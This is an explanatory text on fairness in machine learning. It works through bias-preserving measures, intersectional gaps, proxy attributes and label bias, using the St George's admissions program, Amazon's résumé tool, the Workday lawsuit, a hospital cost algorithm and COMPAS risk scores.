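Even with complete records, a developer has to choose a measure of fairness. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021), in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, argue that many popular measures fit poorly with the purpose of EU law. They call a measure "bias preserving" if a model that copies its training labels perfectly always passes it, and "bias transforming" if such a model can fail.

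Equalised odds, which compares error rates between groups, is bias preserving. A model that reproduced the Adult census labels perfectly would satisfy it, with a false positive rate of 0 and a true positive rate of 1 for both women and men. The model would also reproduce the whole income gap between men and women, so it would fail a test of equal rates of positive predictions. Wachter and her co-authors argue that EU law aims both to prevent new discrimination and to reduce historical inequality. On this reading, developers should have to justify using a bias-preserving measure to make decisions about people, and bias-transforming measures are the better default.

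The argument is stronger when the labels are past decisions, which may be prejudiced, than when they record something that affects the borrower, such as whether a loan was repaid. When the lender in the earlier example lowered its threshold for the protected group, it approved 30 more people with an estimated 60% chance of repayment. If the estimates are right, about 12 will default, which will damage their credit records and make it harder for them to get another loan. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) proves that requiring equal approval rates can, in this way, leave the protected group worse off than ordinary profit-seeking lending would.

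Wachter and her co-authors can reply that equal rates are not the only alternative, since a lender could offer smaller loans or better terms. They can also reply that their proposal requires a justification for error-based measures but does not ban them. Accurate repayment records are a plausible justification, but the lender should then have to show that the records are accurate for both groups, which a comparison of errors assumes.

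### One column at a time

Most researchers test whichever protected attributes a public dataset happens to contain, rather than starting from a legal list. They even use the German credit field that combines sex with marital status. They usually reduce each attribute to two categories and examine attributes separately. For example, d'Alosio and Moussa tested *FairRF* on 11 combinations of a dataset and an attribute. They mainly used measures of group discrimination because earlier studies use group measures more often than individual ones.

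The method requires a protected attribute with two values. The program can alter the training data by flipping a random share of these values with the formula f(x) = 1 − x, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. Flipping half of them makes the column useless for prediction, so the model cannot learn a direct link between sex and the outcome. The formula does not work for an attribute with five racial groups, so a researcher has to merge them first, usually into "white" and "non-white". A lender that approves Asian applicants more often than white applicants and Black applicants less often could then score close to zero for discrimination.

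Examining attributes separately also leaves room for the fairness gerrymandering described earlier, as in this invented example of a lender with 2,000 applications.

| Group | Applicants | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 100 | 32 | 32% |
| Black men | 100 | 68 | 68% |
| White women | 900 | 468 | 52% |
| White men | 900 | 432 | 48% |

A lender can approve 50% of women, 50% of men, 50% of Black applicants and 50% of white applicants, yet approve Black women less than half as often as Black men. The differences in approval rate by sex and by race are both zero, so neither score shows this gap. *FairRF* includes two measures for combinations of attributes, but such measures are still less common than single-attribute ones.

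Courts have also made the mistake of considering protected attributes only separately. *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (Crenshaw, 1989) discusses a case against General Motors, which had hired no Black women before 1964. When the company later dismissed workers, starting with the most recently hired, the Black women hired after 1970 lost their jobs. In 1976 a court rejected their claim of sex discrimination because the company had hired white women earlier, and refused to let them combine race and sex in one claim. Other US courts have since accepted combined claims. But in *Parris* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that a rule that discriminates neither by age nor by sexual orientation cannot discriminate by the two together.

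An analyst who tests every combination of protected attributes soon runs out of data. Five racial groups, two sexes, three marital statuses, five age bands and a yes-or-no entry for public assistance give 5 × 2 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 300 combinations, without counting religion or national origin. A dataset of 1,000 loans would have an average of about three people in each. With 100 people and an approval rate near 50%, chance alone can move the observed rate by about 10 points in either direction. With 10 people, it can move the rate by about 31 points, which is enough to hide a pattern like the one for Black women in the table, or to produce one where none exists. An analyst who ran 300 tests at the usual 5% level would also expect about 15 false alarms even if the lender treated everyone equally.

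Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, deal with this by multiplying each group's gap by its share of the population:

(group's share of all people) × |group's approval rate − overall approval rate| ≤ γ

γ is the largest value that the analyst will tolerate. An algorithm searches for the group that exceeds this limit by the most, so nobody has to list every combination. Black women in the example are 5% of applicants and their rate is 18 points below the overall rate, which gives 0.05 × 0.18 = 0.009, so the lender passes if the limit is 0.01. Weighting by group size keeps chance results in tiny groups from dominating, but it also means that a lender can treat a smaller group worse and still pass.

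An attribute-flip test does not need large groups, since an analyst can change both race and sex on a single application and see whether the decision changes. But the test misses proxies for those attributes, and to find them the analyst still has to compare outcome rates between groups that may contain only a few people.

### Groups that no list names

Models can also put people at a disadvantage for reasons no legislature has considered, such as which web browser they use or when they shop. Wachter (2022), in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability*, argues that the law should protect some of these groups even when they do not correspond to a group already protected. People usually do not know that a model has placed them in such a group and cannot easily leave it, so membership limits their lives much as an inborn characteristic would.

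It is difficult to decide where the list of protected attributes should end, because every classifier puts some group at a disadvantage. A lender could not judge applications without treating people with unpaid debts differently, for example. The EU's Court of Justice has been unwilling to extend a closed list of protected grounds by analogy. In *Kaltoft* (2014), it held that obesity is not a protected ground in itself, though it may count as a disability if it limits a person's working life.

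Existing lists of protected attributes are broader than the usual examples suggest. US credit law protects people who have complained about a debt collector, a group defined only by an action that lawmakers did not want lenders to punish. Congress could protect other conduct in the same way.

Individual fairness needs no list of protected attributes, because it requires a lender to treat any two similar applicants similarly, even if they use different browsers. The similarity measure replaces the list, so whoever designs it has to decide whether a browser, a postcode or an unpaid debt should matter for a loan.

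## Medical school and job applications: learning from prejudiced past decisions

The German credit records show whether borrowers repaid, but schools and employers often have only records of whom they chose in the past. A model trained on those records imitates those choices. St George's Hospital Medical School in London used such a program in the 1980s to decide which applicants to interview, and an official inquiry later established how it worked.

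### A program fitted to human selectors

About 2,000 people a year applied to St George's for 150 places. The school interviewed roughly a quarter of them and offered places to about 70% of interviewees, so most rejections came at the first stage, when selectors read the application forms. IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* describes how Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean and one of the selectors, began writing a program in the 1970s to take over this work. He wanted to save time and hoped a program would treat applicants more consistently than a group of people could.

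Franglen studied how he and his colleagues graded the forms, then adjusted the program until its grades matched theirs. In 1979 the program and the selectors graded the same applicants and agreed 90% to 95% of the time. By 1982 the program did all the initial selection. Franglen had done by hand what a training algorithm does automatically, with his colleagues' grades as the labels.

The national application form did not ask about race. Lowry and Macpherson explained in *A Blot on the Profession* (1988), an editorial in the British Medical Journal, that the school deduced it from each applicant's surname and place of birth. The program then classed people as "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian". Sex had its own entry on the screen. The inquiry found that applicants with non-European names lost 15 points and women lost 3 points on average, whatever their academic record.

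Collier (2020), in *a racist episode a necessary reminder*, recounts how he discovered the discrimination in November 1986, when he was a senior lecturer at the school. He asked William Evans, an administrator who was entering an application, to make the applicant a white man, and the score was 19. When the same application was changed to "female/non Caucasian", the score was 37. Low scores were good, and Evans told him that the first version would get an interview and the second would not.

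Collier's test was a counterfactual pair test. The 18-point difference equals the sum of the 15 and 3 points that the inquiry later reported. Because he changed race and sex together, his test alone could not show how much each one mattered. By the inquiry's figures, a white woman with the same application would have scored about 22 and a non-Caucasian man about 34.

### Why agreement with the selectors looked like success

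The school's administrators took the 1979 comparison as proof that the program could replace the selectors. This assumed that the selectors' grades were correct. If the selectors marked down women and people with foreign names, a program had to do the same to agree with them fully. Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program reflected existing bias and did not add any.

The program's high rate of agreement with the selectors did not reveal its prejudice, partly because the discrimination affected a small share of applicants. As many as 60 of the 2,000 applicants each year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or race. Suppose the selectors had discriminated to the same extent. With a fixed number of interviews, a fair program would have interviewed these 60 people in place of 60 others, changing 120 decisions, or 6% of the total. If it had matched the selectors on everything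 else, it would have agreed with them 94% of the time. That is within the range the real program achieved, so the agreement rate could not be used to tell a fair program from a prejudiced one.

As with the census classifiers, a high overall figure can hide a large effect on a small group. *Figure it out* (Younge, 1995) describes all 60 applicants as non-Caucasian. If, hypothetically, 300 of the 2,000 applicants had been non-Caucasian, losing 60 interviews would have lowered that group's interview rate by 20 percentage points.

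Franglen got the consistency he wanted. Before 1982, a selector who disregarded names may have given some applicants a fair reading, whereas the program penalized names the same way on every form. But the penalty was now a number that investigators could read. A committee's prejudice is much harder to prove, and IEEE Spectrum suggests that other British universities escaped scrutiny because they had never put their prejudice in writing.

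### What the inquiry found and what the student numbers hid

Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that then enforced Britain's race discrimination law. The commission's *Medical school admissions* (1988), published on 25 February, found that the school had discriminated by race and sex. Four days later, a minister told Parliament that the school accepted the allegations as proven and had changed its procedures, according to Hansard's *st georges medical school* (1988). The commission chose not to issue a formal notice against the school, which offered places to three people it had previously rejected.

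Accounts differ on who knew that the program included race. The school said it did not know and that nobody had raised the point in reviews. IEEE Spectrum reports that an internal review noticed the rules about names and birthplaces, and that Franglen assured the committee the rules came from past admissions data and would have only marginal effects. Collier adds that Evans had complained in 1984 and that a manager told him to keep the matter confidential. The inquiry criticised the many selectors who did not know what the program contained, as well as those who knew and did not report it.

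A simple group test would have missed the discrimination, because the school looked unusually diverse. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. Younge explains that many rejected applicants later got good exam results and entered through clearing, which fills empty places after the results come out. About 37% of non-Caucasian students had come in this way, compared with 11% of Caucasian students. The student count therefore reflected both the program's decisions and a later process that partly reversed them.

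Comparing interview rates by race, especially among applicants with similar grades, would have revealed the gap. But that requires knowing every applicant's race, which the application form didn't record. The commission recommended adding a question about race, and national monitoring began in 1990. Lowry and Macpherson called it ironic that minority applicants had to be identified to be protected. Lenders face the same difficulty when the law bars them from recording applicants' race.

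The new records soon suggested that St George's was not the only school that discriminated. McManus, Richards and colleagues (1995), in *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups*, followed 6,901 applicants to Britain's 28 medical schools in 1990. A European surname predicted acceptance better than ethnic origin did, as would be expected if selectors were reacting to the names on the forms.

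### Amazon's résumé scores

Amazon's recruiting program learned to penalise women without anyone writing that rule into it. In *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, Dastin (2018) reported for Reuters that a team in Edinburgh had been building the program since 2014 to rate job candidates from one to five stars. The team created 500 models, each for a particular type of job and location, and trained them on résumés sent to Amazon over ten years, mostly by men. Each model learned to recognise about 50,000 terms.

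By 2015 the company had realised that the ratings for software developers and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. The models gave little weight to skills that most technical applicants listed, such as programming languages, and favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

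Goodman, in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, argues that a tool that looks for résumés like those in its training data is virtually certain to reproduce the existing workforce. Whether it does depends on what the models learned to predict. Suppose 900 men and 100 women apply and the company hires 10% of each. The word "women's" then doesn't help predict who gets hired, so training a model to predict hiring gives no basis for penalizing the word, even though most applicants are men. A penalty would arise if the company had hired women at a lower rate, or if the models rewarded résumés for resembling those of earlier applicants. Dastin does not specify what the models were trained to predict, so either explanation is possible.

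Amazon edited the models to make them neutral towards the terms it had found, but Dastin's sources said the models might still sort candidates in other ways that could discriminate. The company disbanded the team by the start of 2017, both because of the prejudice and because the models recommended unqualified people and their results were almost random.

The evidence about Amazon's tool is much weaker than for St George's, where investigators examined the program and the school accepted their findings. Dastin relied on five anonymous sources who knew about the project, and they said recruiters looked at the recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", though it did not dispute that they had seen the recommendations. Nobody has published the size of the gap between women's and men's ratings, or shown that any woman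 lost a job because of it.

### Why deleting the protected column fails

A hypothetical example shows why Amazon's edits could give little assurance. An employer receives equal numbers of applications from equally qualified women and men. In the past, its selectors interviewed 70% of the men and 30% of the women, a discrimination score of −0.40. The employer deletes the sex column and trains a model on the phrases in the résumés.

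Each phrase is a weak proxy attribute, which appears on 60% of men's résumés and 40% of women's. Someone who guesses an applicant's sex from one phrase is right only 60% of the time. But every further phrase multiplies the odds. For a résumé that contains three of them:

odds that the applicant is a man = (0.6 / 0.4) × (0.6 / 0.4) × (0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 3.4 to 1

The probability that a man wrote this résumé is therefore 3.4 / 4.4, or about 77%. With an odd number n of such phrases, the best guess is "man" when more than half of them are present. The share of correct guesses is:

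accuracy = Σ (n choose k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4ⁿ⁻ᵏ, added up over every k greater than n/2

The model learns that résumés with more of these phrases led to more interviews, and it never predicts anyone's sex. If the employer now interviews everyone whose predicted chance of an interview is above 50%, it interviews the people who have more than half of the phrases.

| Number of phrases | Accuracy of guessing sex | Men interviewed | Women interviewed | Discrimination score |
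|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 40.0% | −0.20 |
| 3 | 64.8% | 64.8% | 35.2% | −0.30 |
| 25 | 84.6% | 84.6% | 15.4% | −0.69 |
| 101 | 97.9% | 97.9% | 2.1% | −0.96 |

If the column for sex were still in the data, the same rule would interview every man and no woman, for a score of −1. Deleting the column helps a great deal if the résumés contain only one informative phrase, but hardly at all if they contain 101. The larger gaps exceed the −0.40 gap in the training data because the cut-off turns a lower chance of an interview into a certain refusal.

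Removing individual phrases does little more. If the employer finds and deletes two of the 101, the accuracy falls from 97.9% to 97.8%. Deleting a much stronger clue, such as the word "women's", does help people whose résumés contain it, but the weaker clues remain.

The example assumes that the phrases occur independently among people of the same sex. Real phrases tend to occur together, so a model would need more of them to reach the same accuracy. Real applicants also differ in their qualifications, and proxies improve a model's predictions less when qualifications explain most of the past decisions. Still, Amazon's models could use about 50,000 terms.

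A counterfactual pair test could have caught Amazon's first problem. A tester would submit two résumés, identical except that one said "women's chess club captain" and the other "chess club captain", and compare their star ratings. After Amazon's edits, the two would presumably have scored the same. To catch the remaining proxies, the tester would have to know which words to change, and few people would think of "executed" as a sign of an applicant's sex.

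Comparing the average ratings of women and men with similar experience could have detected the combined effect of all the proxies, because it doesn't require a list of suspicious words. But Amazon would have had to know or estimate each applicant's sex and repeat the comparison for each of the 500 models, and some of the technical jobs may have had too few women for a reliable result.

### Mobley v. Workday

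Applicants rarely learn how a program scored them, and few have sued. The most prominent case began in February 2023, when Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday. More than 11,500 organisations use the company's software. As Columbus' BIN 1230 reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* (2026), Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's tools and got none of them. He and three other plaintiffs allege that the tools disadvantage Black applicants, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities.

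The plaintiffs claim that Workday trains its AI on data on employers' existing workforces, which would carry past hiring patterns into new decisions. Workday disputes this and says that its tools assess only qualifications. The plaintiffs also point to possible proxies. Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which could signal his race. Another plaintiff, who has had cancer and has asthma, alleges that employment gaps and medical leave can reveal an illness. An employer might defend the use of employment gaps as an explanatory attribute by arguing that recent experience matters for the job.

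The judge, Rita Lin, rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate, so the case rests on disparate impact. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed people over 40 to join the age claim as a group. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the standard for this step is low. More than 15,000 people have since joined.

On 6 March 2026, Lin held that the federal law against age discrimination lets job applicants, not only employees, bring disparate-impact claims, as HR Dive (2026) reported. She dismissed the California claims and one disability claim but let the plaintiffs rewrite them, and on 22 June she allowed the rewritten claims to proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that California law can apply because Workday allegedly designs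 and runs the tools from its headquarters there. Lin dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it, so she did not rule on how the tools treat them. In July she refused to let Workday appeal the age ruling immediately.

None of these rulings finds that Workday's tools discriminate. On a motion to dismiss, the judge decides whether the complaint would describe a breach of the law if everything in it were true, and does not weigh evidence about what the software did. If the judge denies the motion, the case continues. To win, the plaintiffs will have to prove that a particular tool caused a gap between groups.

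Mobley's rejections can't prove this by themselves. The plaintiffs cite testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. If each applicant had sent 100 of those applications, and each application had a random 1-in-13 chance of success, about 1,300 people would still have received no offers.

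A group test would be better evidence, but the necessary records may be missing. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises two 10 November filings in which Workday says that the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation and did not analyse age, because the data the company handed over contain no ages. Workday has tested its own tools for bias, but a June ruling lets it withhold the results as confidential legal communications, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. A counterfactual pair test, such as replacing Morehouse with a comparable college, would require access to the tools as individual employers had set them up.

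Workday also argues that for most of the 15,000 people there is no evidence that its AI scored them. It says that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. This similarity supports Workday's point that applicants can't tell from a rejection whether the AI was involved. But it is weak evidence that the features made no difference, because people who join such a lawsuit are mostly people whom employers turned down. A proper comparison would include all applicants and check whether the gap in outcomes between older and younger applicants was larger where employers used the features.

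The plaintiffs asked in September to bring their claims on behalf of everyone affected, which Workday says could mean millions of applicants. Workday opposes this and wants Judge Lin to break up the existing age group. Lin will hear both disputes on 9 March 2027 and consider whether the applicants' claims are similar enough to try together.

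## Health costs and arrests: outcomes that stand in for what was meant

The labels at St George's were the selectors' own decisions. Other labels stand in for what the model's user wants to know, as health spending does for illness and arrests do for crime. Researchers call it label bias when the stand-in relates differently to the real target in different groups. A model can then predict the stand-in accurately for everyone and still be wrong about the real target for one group.

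### Choosing patients by predicted cost

Many US hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, these tools score about 200 million Americans a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of the most widely used tools, using data from a large teaching hospital. Outsiders rarely see how commercial software works, but the researchers had this tool's inputs, its scores and the label it was trained to predict, along with the patients' later medical records.

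The sample covered 2013 to 2015 and contained 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white, all insured. The tool used the previous year's insurance claims, which listed age, sex, diagnoses, treatments, medicines and costs, to predict each patient's total medical spending in the coming year. Race was not an input. Patients in the top 3% of scores qualified for the programme automatically. The hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling their other patients who scored above the 55th percentile.

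At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. To estimate the effect on selection, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

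A simple group test would have found that the tool favoured Black patients. Black patients accounted for only 12% of the yearly records, so the tool selected roughly 4.5% of Black patients and 2.8% of white patients. With selection as the favourable outcome, the discrimination score is about +0.017. But Black patients were much sicker, with an average of 1.9 active conditions compared with 1.2. The disadvantage appears only when the analyst compares equally ill patients, which means treating illness as an explanatory attribute.

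### How accurate cost predictions understate illness

Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, spending on Black patients was $1,801 a year lower than on white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons. Poverty can make it harder to travel to a clinic or take time off work, even for people with insurance. Some doctors treat Black patients differently, and some Black patients distrust the health system. Black patients also had less specialist treatment and surgery, but more emergency visits and dialysis.

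Training teaches a model to match these spending records. Suppose each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of spending on a white patient but $1,500 on a Black patient, and the programme accepts anyone whose predicted cost is at least $6,000. Even if the model predicts every patient's cost perfectly, the programme will accept white patients who have three conditions, but Black patients only if they have four.

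The model can do this without data on anyone's race. Last year's bills show that a patient received little care, and patients who received little care last year tend to cost less next year. Leaving race out of the inputs therefore didn't prevent the discrimination, and it guaranteed that the tool would pass an attribute-flip test.

Checking the predictions against the label would not have revealed the problem either. A score is calibrated if people with the same score have the same average outcome, regardless of group. This score was close to calibrated for cost but not for health. At the median score, Black patients went on to incur $5,147 in costs and white patients $4,995.

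Cost was a reasonable label to try, because the programme aimed partly to save money and the whole industry used similar labels. But Obermeyer and colleagues argue that such programmes mainly prevent emergencies and can increase spending on routine care. Total cost is therefore a doubtful guide even to how much the programme could save.

The number of chronic conditions is also a stand-in for health, because it counts only diagnosed illnesses. Black patients in the sample were sicker than white patients but made fewer outpatient visits, 4.3 a year compared with 4.9. If some of their illnesses went undiagnosed, the true gap in health at a given score was larger than the measured one.

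### Training on other labels

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models on two-thirds of the hospital's data, again without race, and tested them on the rest. The models differed only in their labels. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Label | Black share of this group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
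| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group, but that group accounted for less of the hospital's spending. Even the highest of the three figures is well below the 46.5% in the simulation, probably because the simulation used patients' actual health in the year in question, which can't be known in advance.

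Doctors made the final enrolment decisions, but they corrected little of the disparity. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores, a difference that could be due to chance. Picking the people with the worst predicted health among those with similar scores would have raised the figure to 26.9%.

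The tool's manufacturer confirmed the result in a separate national group of about 3.7 million insured patients. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. When the manufacturer and the researchers tried a label that combined health with cost, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. They planned to build similar improvements into later versions. The researchers also offered other organisations free help with removing bias from health algorithms, according to NIHCM's *Research Insights*.

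Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel found that a hospital can reduce the problem even if cost is the only label it has. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024), they trained two models to predict future cost, one on 150 attributes and the other on only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past costs and demographic details. The smaller model found more of the patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year, and selected more Black patients, whatever the size of the programme. Past costs help predict future costs, but they also reflect differences in how much care people received. The study used artificial records that imitate the hospital's confidential ones, so a test on real patients would be more convincing.

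A hospital may also be able to compare labels before it builds a full model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tests a method for this on the same three kinds of label and reports that 1,024 patients were enough to identify the least biased one.

In 2020 Congress asked a federal health agency to review algorithms that use race or ethnicity. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*, which describes the agency's call for evidence, gives the example of a kidney function formula whose adjustment for race implied that Black people have healthier kidneys than otherwise similar white people. This could restrict Black patients' access to transplants. The cost model did not use race, but it too could make Black patients look healthier than they were.

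### Risk scores in Broward County

The hospital could check costs against diagnoses and blood tests, but courts have no comparable record of who actually commits crimes. COMPAS, a commercial tool made by Northpointe (now Equivant), uses a questionnaire and official records to rate a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to help decide which defendants to release before trial.

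In 2016 journalists at ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, obtained the county's scores from 2013 and 2014 and matched them with later criminal records. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, not counting traffic tickets and some minor violations. It treats scores of 5 or more as "higher risk".

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
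|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate: share arrested again | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate: share rated higher risk, among those not arrested again | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate: share rated low risk, among those arrested again | 28% | 48% |
| Predictive value: share arrested again, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants, because those who were not arrested again were nearly twice as likely as comparable white defendants to have received a higher-risk rating. Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" this conclusion. The company pointed to the ratings' predictive value, since a higher-risk rating meant roughly the same chance of arrest for either group.

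Both sides used the same counts but divided them differently. A defendant who will not reoffend has reason to care about the false positive rate. A judge sees only the score and doesn't know who will reoffend, so predictive value is more useful in court.

ProPublica also reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher-risk rating than white defendants of the same sex and similar age, criminal history and later arrests. For this comparison, ProPublica sorted people into only three age bands, although age was the strongest predictor of the score, so age differences within the bands could account for some of the 45%.

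ProPublica's COMPAS dataset became one of the most popular in fairness research, but a mistake in it went unnoticed for three years. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, showed that ProPublica had kept people in the data if it could follow them for two years or if they had been arrested again. The records ended in the spring of 2016, too early to follow anyone scored after 1 April 2014 for two years, so those people stayed in the data only if the police arrested them again.

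This wrongly added 998 people to the dataset, all of whom had new arrests. Removing them lowers the overall rearrest rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The predictive value falls from 63% to 55% for Black defendants and from 59% to 49% for white defendants, so about half of the higher-risk ratings were not followed by a new arrest. The false positive rates do not change, because they are calculated only from people without a new arrest. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds. Northpointe's reply used the same faulty data, so its predictive values were too high.

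### Why equal predictive value and equal error rates conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the disagreement follows from arithmetic. In any group, the measures obey this equation:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, PPV is the predictive value, and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. If two groups have the same predictive value and the same false negative rate but different base rates, the equation gives them different false positive rates.

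An invented example with 1,000 people in each group shows why. Half of the first group and 30% of the second are arrested again. The last two columns show two ways of scoring the second group.

| | First group | Second group, same predictive value | Second group, same error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrested again | 500 | 300 | 300 |
| Arrested again and rated higher risk | 300 | 180 | 180 |
| Not arrested again but rated higher risk | 200 | 120 | 280 |
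| False negative rate | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 200 / 500 = 40% | 120 / 700 = 17% | 280 / 700 = 40% |
| Predictive value | 300 / 500 = 60% | 180 / 300 = 60% | 180 / 460 = 39% |

The second group contains fewer people who will be arrested and more who will not. To keep the predictive value at 60%, the score can wrongly flag only 120 of the 700 people who are not arrested. Wrongly flagging 40% of them, as in the first group, would add 160 mistakes and make a higher-risk rating much less likely to be correct. The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or if the score never flags anyone wrongly, but no real risk score is that accurate. Chouldechova cites a similar result by Kleinberg and colleagues, who prove that calibration conflicts with giving both groups the same average score among people who reoffend and the same average score among people who do not.

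A court can choose which measure to equalise, but each choice has drawbacks. In the Broward data, matching Black defendants' false positive rate and predictive value to those of white defendants would mean missing about 70% of the Black defendants who were later arrested, instead of 28%. Using a different threshold for each group could equalise both error rates, but the court would give up equal predictive value and, as in the lending example, treat some people with the same score differently.

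Unequal error rates matter most when a higher-risk rating leads to a harsher penalty. Suppose a court adds six months to the sentence of everyone with such a rating. Chouldechova's formula gives the average difference between Black and white defendants who are not arrested again:

6 months × (0.45 − 0.23) ≈ 1.3 months

Black defendants who do not reoffend would serve 1.3 months longer on average, even though the score has nearly the same predictive value for both groups. If the court instead used the rating to offer drug treatment or job training, the same errors would give more of these defendants a benefit.

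### When arrests misrepresent crime

This arithmetic assumes that the recorded outcome is true. A "false positive" in the Broward data is someone rated high risk whom the police did not arrest again, which includes people who committed crimes without getting caught. Chouldechova cites 2015 FBI figures showing that the police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If the chance of getting caught differs by race, the base rates, error rates and predictive values are all wrong as measures of offending.

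A model that predicted every arrest correctly would still reproduce any racial difference in policing, yet it would pass all of these tests, as would a model that copied the census labels perfectly.

Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, worked out how far hidden offences could change the Broward results. Some commentators saw the unequal error rates as a mere side effect of unequal base rates, which suggests that they would vanish if the groups offended equally. To test this, Fogliato and colleagues assumed that the records were complete for Black defendants but missed enough white reoffenders to make the true rates equal. That requires about 295 more white reoffenders, or 12% of the white defendants. Nobody knows which people they would be, so the formulas give a range for each measure. Applied to ProPublica's original counts,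 they produce these figures:

| | Black defendants | White defendants, as recorded | White defendants, with 295 hidden reoffenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 39% | 51% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% | 5% to 29% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% | 37% to 60% |
| Predictive value | 63% | 59% | 59% to 94% |

Even if both groups offended equally, the gaps in both error rates would remain however COMPAS rated the hidden reoffenders. Northpointe's defence would also weaken. If COMPAS rated the hidden reoffenders higher risk as often as it did white defendants who were rearrested, its predictive value would be about 77% for white defendants and 63% for Black defendants. The same rating would then exaggerate the risk of Black defendants relative to white ones.

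This calculation assumes equal offending, which the arrest records cannot confirm or refute. Other evidence suggests that whether the assumption holds depends on the crime. Fogliato and colleagues cite surveys in which white people were at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, though Black people were more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. For violent crime, limited evidence suggests that unequal policing contributes much less to the difference in arrests. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) describes earlier research that found arrests for violent crimes to be an almost racially unbiased measure of offending, but treats the question as unsettled.

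A court could reduce label bias by predicting only arrests for violent crime, but these are rarer and harder to predict. ProPublica found that only 20% of the people COMPAS predicted would commit a violent crime went on to do so.

*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues that COMPAS is biased as a measure of reoffending but not as a measure of rearrest. The distinction is useful, but the Broward data do not fully support either claim. COMPAS is unbiased as a measure of rearrest only if bias is judged by predictive value or calibration, because its error rates for rearrest are far from equal across groups. It is plausibly biased as a measure of reoffending, especially for drug crimes, but measuring that bias would require a record of offences that did not lead to arrest.

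### Comparing individuals by cost or prior arrests

Individual tests are also subject to label bias if they use the same kind of record to decide who is similar. In the earlier example, a white patient with three conditions and a Black patient with four both cost $6,000 a year. A similarity measure based on cost treats them as identical, so a model that gives them the same score passes the test, although one is sicker. If two patients have three conditions each, but the white patient costs $6,000 and the Black patient $4,500, the measure counts them as different, and a model can choose only the white patient and still pass. Measuring similarity by diagnoses would expose this unequal treatment of equally sick patients.

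Prior arrests cause the same problem in court. Suppose the police make an arrest for one offence in five in a heavily policed neighbourhood and one in ten elsewhere. If two defendants each have two prior arrests, the one from the heavily policed neighbourhood has probably committed about 10 offences and the one from elsewhere about 20. An individual test that compares arrest records requires the model to give them similar scores.

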